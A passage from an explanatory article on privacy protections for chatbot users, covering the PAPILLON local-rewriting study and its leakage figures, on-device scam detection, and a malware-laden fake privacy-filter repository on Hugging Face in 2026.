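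In a 2024 study, the computer scientist Li Siyan and colleagues tested a similar approach, a system called PAPILLON. A local model rewrites the user's request, sends the new version to a cloud model and uses the reply to write the final answer. The researchers used requests containing personal details from real chatbot conversations. Answer quality stayed high for 85.5% of the requests, but 7.5% of the personal details still reached the cloud model.

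That is a large reduction, but the remaining facts may still identify someone, as with the anonymised ChatGPT logs. A cloud model can also infer traits that the text doesn't state.

Other local defences, such as the call alerts on Pixel phones and Gemini Nano's checks in Chrome, look for scams, but few independent studies appear to have measured how many people they protect.

Criminals have exploited the demand for such tools. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers when people ran it. Hugging Face showed more than 200,000 downloads before removing it in May 2026. Some people who downloaded the program may never have run it, so the number of victims is unknown.
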